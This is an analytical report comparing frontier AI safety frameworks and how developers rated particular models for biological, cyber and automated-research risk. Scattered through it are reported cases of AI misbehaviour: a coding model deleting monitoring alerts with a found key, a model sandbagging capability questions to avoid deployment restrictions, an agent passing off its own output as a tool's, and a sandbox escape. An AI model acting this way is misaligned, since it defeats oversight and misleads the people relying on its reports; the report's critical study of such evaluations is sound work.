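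Comparing every model with the same old baseline prevents risk from building up unnoticed. If developers compared each model only with the one before it, ten releases that each added 2 points would raise the success rate by 20 points, and none of them would look important. A fixed baseline counts the whole increase. But it gets harder to test against every year, because evaluators have to keep the comparison group from using any tool with AI built into it, including ordinary search engines. It also becomes less useful for judging what a particular release would change. Once many public models are past the threshold, a new model can get a high level without giving anyone an ability they lacked before its release.

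Developers still compare a model with current ones when they decide whether to release it. Google leaves other AI models out of its threshold definition but considers them when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This is true of a single release, but if two developers both have capable models with few safeguards, each can point to the other's model, and neither has a reason to add protections first.

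Anthropic, by contrast, must assess in its Risk Reports the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and acknowledge when that risk is significant even if rivals' models pose it too. The company may still argue that its models make little difference given what others have released. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report. Readers can see when the company uses the argument.

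### Doubling the pace of AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most detailed in any of the three companies' frameworks, and one of the few with a number in it. Anthropic considers it met in either of two situations. In one, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. In the other, AI progress speeds up dramatically, and for this Anthropic sets several conditions:

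- It observes or expects AI abilities to improve at double the usual rate. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and with the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
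- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

"Double the rate" means two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and also make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together increase scale 9-fold (3 × 3). Two such years give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so progress at double the rate would mean an 81-fold increase in one year, not 18-fold. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

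Anthropic deliberately excludes one kind of acceleration from the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual rate, perhaps because new ideas were getting harder to find, but AI tools brought it back to the usual rate. AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met because the overall rate would be unchanged. The threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing AI improvement, and Anthropic argues that a steady rate gives no strong reason to expect that.

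The threshold is detailed and includes the number 2, but applying it still requires judgement about the words "expect", "plausible", "substantially" and "likely". "Expect" matters most because it allows the company to assign the level based on a forecast. Anthropic did so in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company determined it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models.

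Google's nearest equivalent applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates as a result. It therefore depends on what has already happened rather than on an ability or a forecast. A company that expects the rate of progress to double next year, but hasn't yet seen any change, could be over Anthropic's threshold but not Google's. A company where AI has already made progress 50% faster could be over Google's threshold but not Anthropic's, since Google requires only "substantial" acceleration.

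The thresholds for replacing researchers differ in similar ways. Google's threshold requires a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI abilities, at roughly comparable cost. A model that could do the work of all researchers at three times the cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

### Levels that measure more than ability

OpenAI's weapons tiers describe what a model can do, and safeguards don't affect them. Other levels combine a model's abilities with the likelihood of harm, the amount of harm or the quality of safeguards, so a change of level is harder to interpret.

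Google's critical levels for misuse depend on "expected harm". To assign a level, Google has to estimate, assuming no safeguards, how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. A model could reach a level because it became more capable or because more people wanted to use it for an attack.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for autonomy and subterfuge. Together, these traits must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic calls its list "capability or usage" thresholds, and this one is mostly about usage. The company could cross it by giving an existing model access to more of its systems. The same model might be below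 the threshold at a small firm that used it only to draft letters.

The definition makes sense because access affects how much damage a system can do. But the level applies to a model in a particular setting, so an outsider can't look it up for the model alone.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control depend partly on safeguards. A model reaches Tier 3 if it surpasses the best human experts at most complex projects, can work alone for long periods and is stealthy enough that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" that it is evading control. If OpenAI built better monitoring, the same model could drop to a lower tier. A Tier 2 model can do the work of a human expert and reliably evade detection. OpenAI doesn't say which tier applies to a model that has the expertise but not the stealth. If Tier 2 requires both, that model would share a tier with a much weaker one, but if either is enough,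 it would share a tier with models that can hide what they are doing. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

Google has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to find out about its own circumstances and use what it learns. A model reaches this level if, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Because the definition includes the evaluators' uncertainty, a model could reach the level either because it is dangerous or because poor tests leave Google knowing too little about it. This is a cautious threshold, but a later drop to a lower level might reflect better tests rather than a safer model.

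In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because a model can cross a capability threshold while the risk is still low. A reader who saw only a single level could not tell whether METR disagreed about the risk or about the threshold.

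### From test results to a release

A developer combines evidence in three steps to get from test results to a release decision. It decides whether each test result is a warning sign, combines the warning signs into a level for each domain, and combines the domain levels into a decision about the model. The frameworks' rules are clearest at the start of this process.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
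|---|---|---|---|
| From test to warning sign | Compare scores with levels set in advance | Compare evidence with an "alert threshold" | No fixed tests named in advance |
| From warning signs to a domain's level | Holistic judgement of all evidence | Assessment by internal and, where needed, outside experts | Written argument in a Risk Report, approved by two officials |
| From domains to release | Remaining risk must be acceptable | Remaining risk must be acceptable for every level reached | Overall assessment of risk, weighed against benefits |

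OpenAI looks for warning signs by running tests that are easy to repeat on many models and comparing the scores with cut-offs chosen beforehand. A score above the cut-off shows only that the model may have reached a threshold, so people have to look at better evidence. A score below it can help rule out that possibility, and the model may then need little further attention. The process therefore depends mostly on the test's ability to catch dangerous models. If evaluators draw out too little of a model's ability, the low score may end the inquiry before any expert gets involved.

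Google sets its alert thresholds to go off early enough that a model won't reach a critical level before the next full assessment. An alert can come from test scores, experts' opinions or other information, so the process is less mechanical than OpenAI's cut-offs. When an alert goes off, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If it judges that the model is still far from that level and the risks are acceptable, it may move the threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was set too low, since an alert that always goes off is useless. But an outsider who hears of no alert can't tell whether the model scored low or Google had raised the threshold.

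None of the companies publishes a formula for assigning a domain's level. OpenAI weighs test scores alongside expert red-teaming, consultations and outside evaluations, and considers how sound the methods were. Google says its assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis". At Anthropic, experts write a report giving the evidence and their reasoning, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

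The rule for combining results into a level can therefore differ between assessments. In one, a single alarming result from the red team might decide the level, as if the company were taking the highest score. In another, the same company might discount an alarming result because three other tests were reassuring, which is closer to taking an average. Both decisions may be right, but because the company chooses the rule along with the level, a reader can't work out what the level would have been under the rule used last time.

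Some definitions include a rule for combining findings. OpenAI's Tier 3 for weapons applies if a model can either help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat or, when connected to laboratory equipment, complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human help. The committee judges only whether the model can do each of these things.

When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as if it had, as it did with Astra. The rule doesn't specify how much doubt the committee needs to make this precautionary classification, and an imaginative reviewer can almost always find some reason for doubt.

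Google deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches no tracked or critical level in any domain. If the model does reach one, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before release. For critical levels, it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. The CBRN chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for instance, has separate assessments against the critical and tracked levels.

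Checking each domain separately works like taking the highest score. A good result for cyber attacks can't make up for an unacceptable one for biological weapons, which is the main strength of the approach. Its weakness is that it ignores the combined risk from domains that each fall just below the limit. Suppose a developer accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe in each domain, and a model fell just below that limit in four domains. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. None of the three companies publishes such a limit, but any rule that clears domains one at a time has this problem.

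Checking each capability separately can also miss risks that come from combining them. A model that is good at only cyber attacks or only evading oversight may be manageable, but one that is good at both could use its hacking skills to escape its monitors. Google partly accounts for this by treating skill at AI research as a factor that could worsen several other routes to harm.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must assess the combined risk and explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but the policy gives no method for either. Decisions can also depend on other companies, so two models with identical test results could be treated differently. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk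 is contained. If a competitor is close behind, this commitment doesn't apply, although the company says it would still strongly consider a pause.

### Rules with a way out

Many of the firmest-looking rules in the frameworks include an exception that leaves the decision to the company. Google recommends a security level for each critical level, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND: "2+" for the three kinds of misuse, 3 for models that accelerate AI research and 4 for models that automate it. But a model can go ahead without the recommended level if Google "otherwise" considers its security adequate, for example because that security matches what other companies provide for similar models, or because the benefits of publishing the model outweigh the risks.

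Google's recommended security levels already reflect a trade-off between preventing theft and allowing innovation. Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyber attacks, but it recommends only level 2+ for such a model. It does so partly because society can adapt and automated defences may improve, and partly because stronger security would slow innovation. A model's level therefore can't be read as a measure of how attractive it would be to thieves.

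Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the threshold for novel weapons, it recommends that developers stop even well-resourced attackers from reliably getting past a model's safeguards or stealing the model, which it thinks would probably require security at roughly RAND's level 4. Anthropic itself plans to apply at least its existing protections to more kinds of use, study the most worrying threats and share its findings with policymakers. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone, because the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others continued.

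The meaning of a level in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has changed a lot. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the current version, crossing a threshold still leads to safeguards and a published assessment, but it no longer automatically leads to a pause for a company without a clear lead. A news report that a model "crossed Anthropic's threshold" may leave readers with the older meaning.

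### The case for judgement

Developers have good reasons for avoiding fixed cut-offs, and Anthropic gave up several after trying them. Its first policy required tests every three months, which the company found made teams prioritize frequent testing over better testing. In its review of the first year, Anthropic reported that one round of tests finished three days late because the teams were improving how they drew out the model's abilities, so the delay that broke the rule also produced better evidence.

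The first policy also called for a safety buffer, so that a model would stay below the threshold even if its scale grew sixfold. Anthropic found that it could not predict abilities that confidently, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer.

Anthropic argues that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. OpenAI's doubts about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench support this argument. Using judgement can also be more cautious than waiting for test results. OpenAI raised Astra's level before any test was conclusive.

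These arguments are strong when applied to tests but weaker as a reason for leaving the thresholds vague. A company can replace an outdated test without changing what it is testing for, and it could say roughly how much uplift counts as "significant" without naming a test. Anthropic, for example, uses a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. This is difficult to measure, and the company has had to clarify it more than once, but whether progress has doubled is a more definite question for critics to argue about than whether help is "significant".

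Judgement is also harder for outsiders to check, as Anthropic concedes. It writes in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. In February 2026, when the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, it wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the model's sabotage risks, so readers had more than the conclusion to examine. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had committed to such a report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable.

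That seems the right response, and it suggests which steps need fixed rules. A cut-off that obliges a company to investigate can be crude, because a false alarm only creates some extra work. Assigning the level may need judgement, but then the company should have to publish how it weighed the evidence, including which result it would have given the most weight if the results had conflicted.

### Grading the frameworks

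Outside researchers have scored the frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from December 2025, graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Two of the most common gaps were that companies didn't state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or specify which AI capabilities would make them pause development.

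The low scores partly reflect a disagreement about method, because a developer that rejects numerical limits on principle loses marks however carefully it exercises judgement. But the criticism about tolerance still applies to newer documents. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a risk is systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework specifies the size of the harm but not what probability of such an incident would be acceptable, whether 1% or one in a million.

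The grades apply to frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, Google's revision and OpenAI's new document. They measure only what companies wrote, so a company that ignores its thorough policy could outscore one that does more than it promises.

A percentage also compresses 65 judgements into one number, which hides where each company is strong or weak. Companies' strengths seem to differ a lot. The study calculates that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, whereas the top-scoring company scored 35%. The 17-point difference comes entirely from criteria on which lower-scoring companies do better, and a ranking by overall score doesn't show which criteria those are.

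## Decisions on particular models

Safety frameworks leave so much to judgement that the rules a developer actually applies become clear only when it rates a model. Developers explain these ratings in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Many of the ratings depend on what the developer does when its tests don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

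Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against theft and misuse that it had not applied to any earlier model. The matching threshold covered models that significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic used "rule-out" tests, where a low score shows that a model is below the threshold, and harder "rule-in" tests, where a high score shows that it is above.

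| Test | Cut-off | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial on planning a biological weapon | 2.8× or less is acceptable, 5× or more adds significant risk | 2.53× | Down, but close |
| Virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% | Up |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 72% | Unclear |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model | Up, but uninformative |
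| Knowledge of biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | Down |
| Laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four sets | Three of four | Down |
| DNA designs that evade screening | A design that works and evades several screening methods | Never both at once | Down |
| Expert red-teaming | None | More risk at some steps, but critical errors | Mixed |

Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards for Opus 4 unless the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic concluded that the reassuring evidence was not enough to show this, so the safeguards applied. A majority vote of the results would have kept the model below the threshold, while taking the highest result would have put it above, but Anthropic used neither rule.

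In the uplift trial, people with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The ratio was about 2.5, but it would have reached 2.8 if the group without Opus 4 had averaged 22.5%. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, so one participant in that group scoring 20 to 25 points lower would have been enough.

The trial also could not realistically have shown that a model was dangerous. With the control group at 25%, even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, so no model could have reached the 5× cut-off. Anthropic's alternative cut-off, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it means a gain of 80 percentage points.

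Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, at ASL-2. Its uplift was much lower, at 1.70×, but its virology scores of 55% and 63.5% were in the range that Anthropic said required further evaluation. Anthropic was satisfied on this test because the scores were below the 80% cut-off for ruling danger in, although for Opus 4 it had asked whether the evidence ruled danger out. The overall decision still looks reasonable given the uplift results, but a reader couldn't have derived it from the cut-offs.

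No outside standard existed for combining such results. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), published the same month, recommended a holistic assessment but conceded it was unclear which combination of evidence would show a model had crossed a biological threshold. Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, asked exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether such tests measured the risk at all.

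Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and that it might remove them if further tests showed the model didn't need them. The level's name made this uncertainty easier to state, because ASL-3 refers to a standard of protection, which a company can apply to any model without claiming anything about what the model can do.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

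OpenAI's scale names the ability itself, so a precautionary label is easier to misread. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treated the model, which could browse the web and run code for its user, as having High biological and chemical capability. It also said that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the ability that defines High.

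| Finding | Direction |
|---|---|
| Answered 4 of 10 very hard biology questions, against an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3 | Up |
| Designed DNA fragments perfectly in nearly every run | Up |
| Seven experts rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 | Up |
| Beat 80% of PhD-level experts on practical laboratory knowledge, but not their consensus answers, as earlier models also did | Mixed |
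| Stayed below the median expert's 42% on correcting laboratory protocols | Down |
| Did no better than earlier models on virology questions with images | Down |
| Failed to run a biological design tool, then presented its own scripts' output as the tool's | Down |
| Made errors that could cost a semi-experienced person months | Down |

Several of these findings are weaker than they look. For the ten hard questions, the biosecurity group SecureBio had picked ones that o3 usually got wrong and that rewarded searching the literature, so the gain over o3 is little evidence of better performance on biology questions in general. In two other SecureBio tests, the agent apparently changed during testing and began answering after about 15 seconds instead of doing long research. Its scores fell below o3's, probably more because of the software than because of the model's ability.

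A model's score can also cross a cut-off without any change in the model. OpenAI had earlier published a score of 43% for o3 on the protocol test, just above the median expert. After further work to remove contamination from leaked answers, o3's score was lower, and every model in the comparison scored below the experts.

OpenAI based its High rating on the trend across models. It said that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several improvements that each looked minor could together push a model over it. Like a fixed baseline, this approach guards against risk building up over many small steps. But it also means that no single row of the table contained the deciding evidence, and that OpenAI could have made the same argument one release earlier or later.

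OpenAI then treated its next flagship, GPT-5, as High in biology "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and did the same for later models in the series. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex still scored below the median expert on the protocol test. OpenAI's card for that model describes it as "High capability" in biology in one place and "High risk" in another, though the framework's levels measure only capability.

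### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first that OpenAI treated as High for cyber attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose one test for each skill. A model had to pass all three tests to be High, but passing them did not prove that it was.

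OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, very capable but not High. The card also gives results from Irregular, an outside security laboratory.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex (not High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (High) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | Same as its successor | Same as its predecessor |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
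| Irregular, network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular, evading detection | 52% | 53% |
| Irregular, multi-stage scenarios | Not given | None solved |

OpenAI says that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the necessary consistency, which OpenAI measured with CVE-Bench. If that test kept the older model at a lower level, the cut-off was between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102.

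The Cyber Range results are a better reason to worry. The new model solved ten of the eleven existing scenarios and two of the four new ones, while its predecessor solved eight of the existing scenarios and none of the new ones. The new model also discovered a route the testers hadn't intended. After setting off alarms in one scenario, it found a key in a log, used it to get into the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. But a scenario counted as solved if one attempt in 16 succeeded, so the results don't show how reliably the model could solve it. The simulated networks also had no defenders who might have stopped an attack.

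Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found the new model "materially similar" to its predecessors. In the multi-stage scenarios, it often started plausibly, then lost track of what it was doing or failed to adapt when an assumption proved wrong. Irregular had run the older models with different software, so the comparison is imperfect. On the same tests, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI hadn't rated High either, outscored the new model, which was rated High, with 100% for network attacks and 80% for finding and exploiting flaws.

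OpenAI's card describes success on the three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. In practice, passing all three was enough for the High label, because OpenAI treats a model as High whenever it can't rule High out. Under this rule, OpenAI is much less cautious about models that narrowly miss one test than about models that pass them all.

### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

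The same week, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. This was the AI R&D-4 threshold in the version of its policy then in force. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, although most of the automated tests meant to rule that out could no longer do so.

| Evidence | Cut-off or yardstick | Result | Direction |
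|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level AI code | 300×, about 40 hours of expert work | 427× with experimental tools, 190× with standard ones | Up |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× | Up |
| Building tools that improve a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 at best | Up |
| Forecasting from data, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 | Down |
| Fixing software bugs that take over an hour | More than 22.5 of 45 | 21.24 on average | Down |
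| Survey of 16 staff | None set in advance | 5 said replacement was likely or already possible; 0 after follow-up | Depends on which count is used |

The bug-fixing test belonged to a lower checkpoint, which Anthropic considered a step on the way to AI R&D-4. Opus 4.6 therefore did not pass a test for the lower level while passing most of the tests for the higher one. Models' abilities don't develop in the step-by-step order that an ordered scale implies.

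The test scores were too high to be informative, so the decision rested mainly on the survey. Anthropic asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools would turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the alarming answers. It had good reason to check, because several had contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that the model couldn't handle week-long tasks. According to the company, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. The card reported that 0 of 16 believed the model could become such a replacement, although it also said that some respondents thought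 the model would already be one if it had sufficiently powerful tools.

METR examined the survey in its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR thought it more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. It had seen only summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But checking only the alarming answers can reduce their number, not increase it. Nobody followed up with the eleven who said "unlikely", though some of them might also have misunderstood the question.

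The most reassuring answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage. It also criticised the framing, because the survey's title included the safety level at stake and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

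Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all had answered no, as many as 17% of its technical staff could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This one deliberately included others, but people who rarely use a model can't judge its limits well. The new group's estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

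Staff surveys are still useful. The respondents knew the work in question, and in their comments they identified weaknesses that no benchmark had measured, such as poor judgment in choosing simple solutions and trouble revising plans. Anthropic had also said it would expect "many" positive answers across most areas of research about a model over the threshold. Five of 16 might not have met that standard, so the company could have published the original count and defended the same decision.

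Anthropic called the result a "gray zone" and described its case for ruling out the threshold as weaker than for any earlier model. Crossing the threshold would have required a particular standard of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals, which its report on sabotage risks provided. In 2025 Anthropic had raised the level for Opus 4 because of its doubts about that model. Nine months later, its doubts about Opus 4.6 led it to take most of the precautions of a higher level without raising the level.

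The biological evidence for Opus 4.6 also conflicted. It was the first Anthropic model to pass the lower cut-off on all six computational biology tasks. In an uplift trial, however, experts got slightly less help from it than from its predecessor and made slightly more critical errors. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the next biological threshold, which concerns help for state programmes. It gave the reassuring trial more weight than the rising test scores, which it had not done for Opus 4, even though that model's trial result was in the acceptable range. The thresholds and trials were different, so the two decisions aren't necessarily inconsistent, but Anthropic did not publish a rule for when a trial should outweigh test scores.

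The company also disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 to find and fix faults in the systems that were testing the model. The company didn't consider this a significant risk, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own test results. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but wrote that "the system for that has broken down" and that every other company's system was worse.

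Three months later, Anthropic relied on a comparison between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not go beyond the abilities of the company's most capable model. Comparing models saves effort, and it's sound if the stronger model is better at every dangerous task. But any mistake in the stronger model's rating carries over to the weaker model.

### Shown, not ruled out, or expected

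By the end of 2026, developers had announced that models were at or over a threshold on three different grounds.

| Decision | Announced level | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 | Not ruled out |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biology | Not ruled out |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, cyber | Not ruled out |
| Astra, 7 August 2026 | Critical, cyber | Not ruled out |
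| Astra, September 2026 | Critical, cyber | Judged to have reached it |
| Anthropic's models, November 2026 | Automated research threshold met | Expected from future models and the pace of progress |

Anthropic has used ASL-3 in two of these senses. It applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, but wrote that it applied the same protections to Opus 4.6 because of the model's "demonstrated capabilities". The last row concerns a newer threshold than the one Anthropic considered for Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show that a later model passed the test that Opus 4.6 failed.

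GPT-6 Astra is the newest of these models with a full set of published findings. The findings behind its level, such as its escape from a browser's sandbox, all support a higher rating. Even so, OpenAI (2026) needed judgement to call Astra its first model to reach Critical. One of OpenAI's two routes to Critical requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems, so evaluators had to generalise from the targets they tested to others.

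The difference between the meanings is easily lost. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI wrote in the card that it could not be certain the model had High ability, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the model was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Fortune (2026) reported both his statement and the company's caveat, but anyone who saw only the post would have taken the level as a finding. In its August announcement about Astra, OpenAI said it had "assessed" earlier models at the High threshold, without separating those that had reached it from those that OpenAI couldn't rule out.

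The two kinds of High call for different responses from readers. A bank that learns a model has broken into well-defended systems should probably speed up its own repairs. If the developer just can't rule out that possibility, the bank might first ask which questions further testing would settle. If the developer later removes the label because of better tests, readers who didn't know it was precautionary may think the developer has lowered its standards.

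Mixing the two meanings also makes it harder to learn from experience. Suppose ten models are labeled High and each has a 30% chance of being over the threshold, so that about three of them are. A researcher who later found few serious incidents involving High models might conclude that the threshold was too strict, even though most of the models had never crossed it.

### The case for precautionary labels

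The main argument for precaution is that leaving out needed safeguards could do far more damage than adding unneeded ones. Suppose extra safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm if the model has crossed the threshold. They're worth adding whenever the chance that it has crossed is above 1%. Trials with ten people per group can't push the probability that low, so the safeguards are usually worth adding without waiting for proof. Boaz Barak of OpenAI made this case for ChatGPT agent. According to Fortune (2025), he said that the company could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

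Another reason is that developers release models faster than researchers can run large trials, and tests generally set only a lower bound on ability. Anthropic added that applying ASL-3 early let it develop and test the protections before it needed them. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. The approach was already spreading. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

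Precautionary safeguards will block some scientists doing legitimate work. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 35% of the biology content that OpenAI's second-stage monitor flagged for ChatGPT agent was not in the dangerous categories, though the figure for ordinary traffic would be different. A precautionary label can also become permanent by default, because a company that has already added the safeguards has less reason to pay for a study of whether they're necessary.

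These drawbacks seem acceptable for threats as severe as biological weapons, and the argument for the safeguards is strong. But that argument doesn't justify leaving the grounds for the rating out of the label, since "High, not ruled out" triggers the same protections as "High" and is only three words longer.

### Disagreement that the level didn't show

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 decision is the most detailed published dissent over one of these ratings, and a single scale from agree to disagree can't capture it. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It also marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. Even without full automation, progress could accelerate dramatically if AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people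 only chose the direction of research.

METR was reassured largely by evidence from after the release, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had used only the evidence in the original report. The rating was "very low" throughout, so it didn't reflect this change in the evidence. The rating may well have been right, but METR's agreement in April doesn't show that Anthropic had adequate grounds for it in February.

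Anthropic made no redactions and let METR say publicly that a review was under way, but it had a general right to veto publication. Under such a veto, readers who see no critical review can conclude little about whether the reviewers agreed with the company. METR wants future agreements to limit the company's control to removing sensitive information.

Companies also have internal critics, such as Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team, which reviewed the findings on Opus 4.6 before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer chose the model's level. The system card describes this review but does not record whether the team would have chosen the same level.

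A document can report evidence that weakens a rating without changing the rating. OpenAI ruled out High ability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model did about as well as earlier models on one test and slightly worse on another. The card also reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo did not find this on the self-improvement tests, so the finding doesn't overturn the rating, but it makes a low score less reassuring. Apollo also gave the model a higher score for sabotage skills (0.88 out of 1) than GPT-5.2 (0.75).

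The broadest reported disagreement concerns models that the public can't examine. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

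This is weaker evidence of staff opinion than the survey on Opus 4.6, because "many" is not a count and readers don't know what question the employees were answering or how Axios found them. But the employees weren't filling in a form that showed which answer would rule out a safety level, and they were discussing a topic the survey had not covered. A person can believe that a model is below every capability threshold and still think it unsafe to release, for example because it evades its monitors. A model's capability level would be the same whether the staff who know the model best trusted those safeguards or feared they would fail.

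## Severity scales for jailbreaks and AI vulnerabilities

When someone gets past a model's safeguards, the developer has to judge how serious the failure is, separately from how capable the model is. In June 2026 a disagreement over one such failure took two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks.

### The suspension of Fable 5

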